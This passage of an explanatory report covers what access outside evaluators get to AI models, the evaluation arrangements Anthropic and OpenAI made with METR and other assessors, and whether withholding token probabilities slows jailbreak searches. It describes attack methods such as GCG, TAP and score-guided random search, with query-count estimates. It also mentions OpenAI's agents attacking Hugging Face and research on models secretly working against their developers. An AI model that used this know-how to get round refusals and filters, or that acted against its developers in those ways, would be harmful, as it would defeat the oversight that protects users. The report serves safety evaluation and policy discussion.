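| Raw weights | Run any gradient attack, fine-tune the model or tamper with it | Filters, tools and instructions outside the model |
| Gradients through a secure interface | Run GCG and similar searches | A copy of the model, and any method the interface doesn't support |
| Token probabilities | Compute the loss and run a score-guided search | Gradients and activations |
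| Filters switched off | See whether the model itself refuses | The resistance of the complete product |
| A description of the defence | Design an adaptive attack | Feedback on attempts that nearly work |

The last two kinds of access can help as much as a gradient, even though they reveal no weights. The search by Nasr and colleagues, for example, did much better against MELON once it had a description of the defence. Testing with the filters off shows how much protection would remain if an attacker got past them, but the evaluator also needs to test with the filters on to learn what a customer could do.

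An interface can limit an evaluator to the methods its designers thought of. Casper and colleagues discuss a proposal to give evaluators full access to a mock version of the model, on which they could develop any test they liked. The company would then run the finished test on the real model. This would work well for fixed tests, but an attack found by gradient search on the mock model would still have to transfer to the real one.

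Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. "We found no jailbreak" is much weaker evidence after a week of text-only testing than after a week with access to the weights and a description of every filter.

### What companies have granted

As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model in which the auditors had more than black-box access and limited documentation. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tested each other's public models. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

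METR has had more access than this. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcements, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is more than customers get, but it isn't white-box access.

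In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

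It is still unclear whether METR's evaluators can use the weights or gradients of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six-person team has company hardware and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV also reports that the team cannot see the model's architecture, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says only that Anthropic can remove certain architecture details from METR's reports. If METR can't see the architecture, it can't write its own code to compute gradients, though Anthropic's internal tools might still compute them for it.

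In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they may get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives more detailed terms. METR will be able to sample from checkpoints, which means running them and collecting the outputs. Goodfire will analyse the model's internals, so it presumably needs at least the activations. The quoted terms don't mention gradients or whether anyone may handle the weights directly.

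These projects are also not mainly about white-box attacks. Apollo, for example, will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will check how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Gradients might matter more to Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, because its planned work for Anthropic includes adversarial testing.

Critics of OpenAI's programme have mostly objected to other limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks.

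Evaluators may also be unable to publish what they see. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and that one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Evaluators who find a working attack on a model would face a similar problem, since publishing the attack could help criminals.

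### Does withholding token probabilities help?

A company can give token probabilities to evaluators without offering them to everyone. Withholding them from the public takes away an attacker's cheapest measure of progress, but a patient attacker can partly replace it. If the model's answers vary, they can send the same prompt n times and count how often it works. When the true chance of success is p, the standard error of the estimate is

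√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose an edit to a prompt raises the chance that the model complies from 0.1% to 0.13%. An attacker who sees only the model's responses must send each version about 100,000 times for the difference to be twice its standard error. With token probabilities, one query per version might be enough. If the edit instead raises the chance from 20% to 26%, the attacker needs about 400 queries per version from responses alone. Withholding probabilities therefore makes random search impractical on a model that nearly always refuses, but only slows it on one that often complies.

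Many attacks, such as TAP and IHO, don't need these estimates because they use the text of the answers as feedback. Companies may reveal the same information elsewhere, as Google did through the training loss that *Fun-tuning* exploited.

Withholding scores therefore mostly delays attackers, which is most useful if the provider also monitors its service for attacks. Withholding them gives no protection once an attacker has the weights. OpenAI often gives token probabilities to GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, so an outside evaluator who doesn't get them has less information than the company uses in its own testing.
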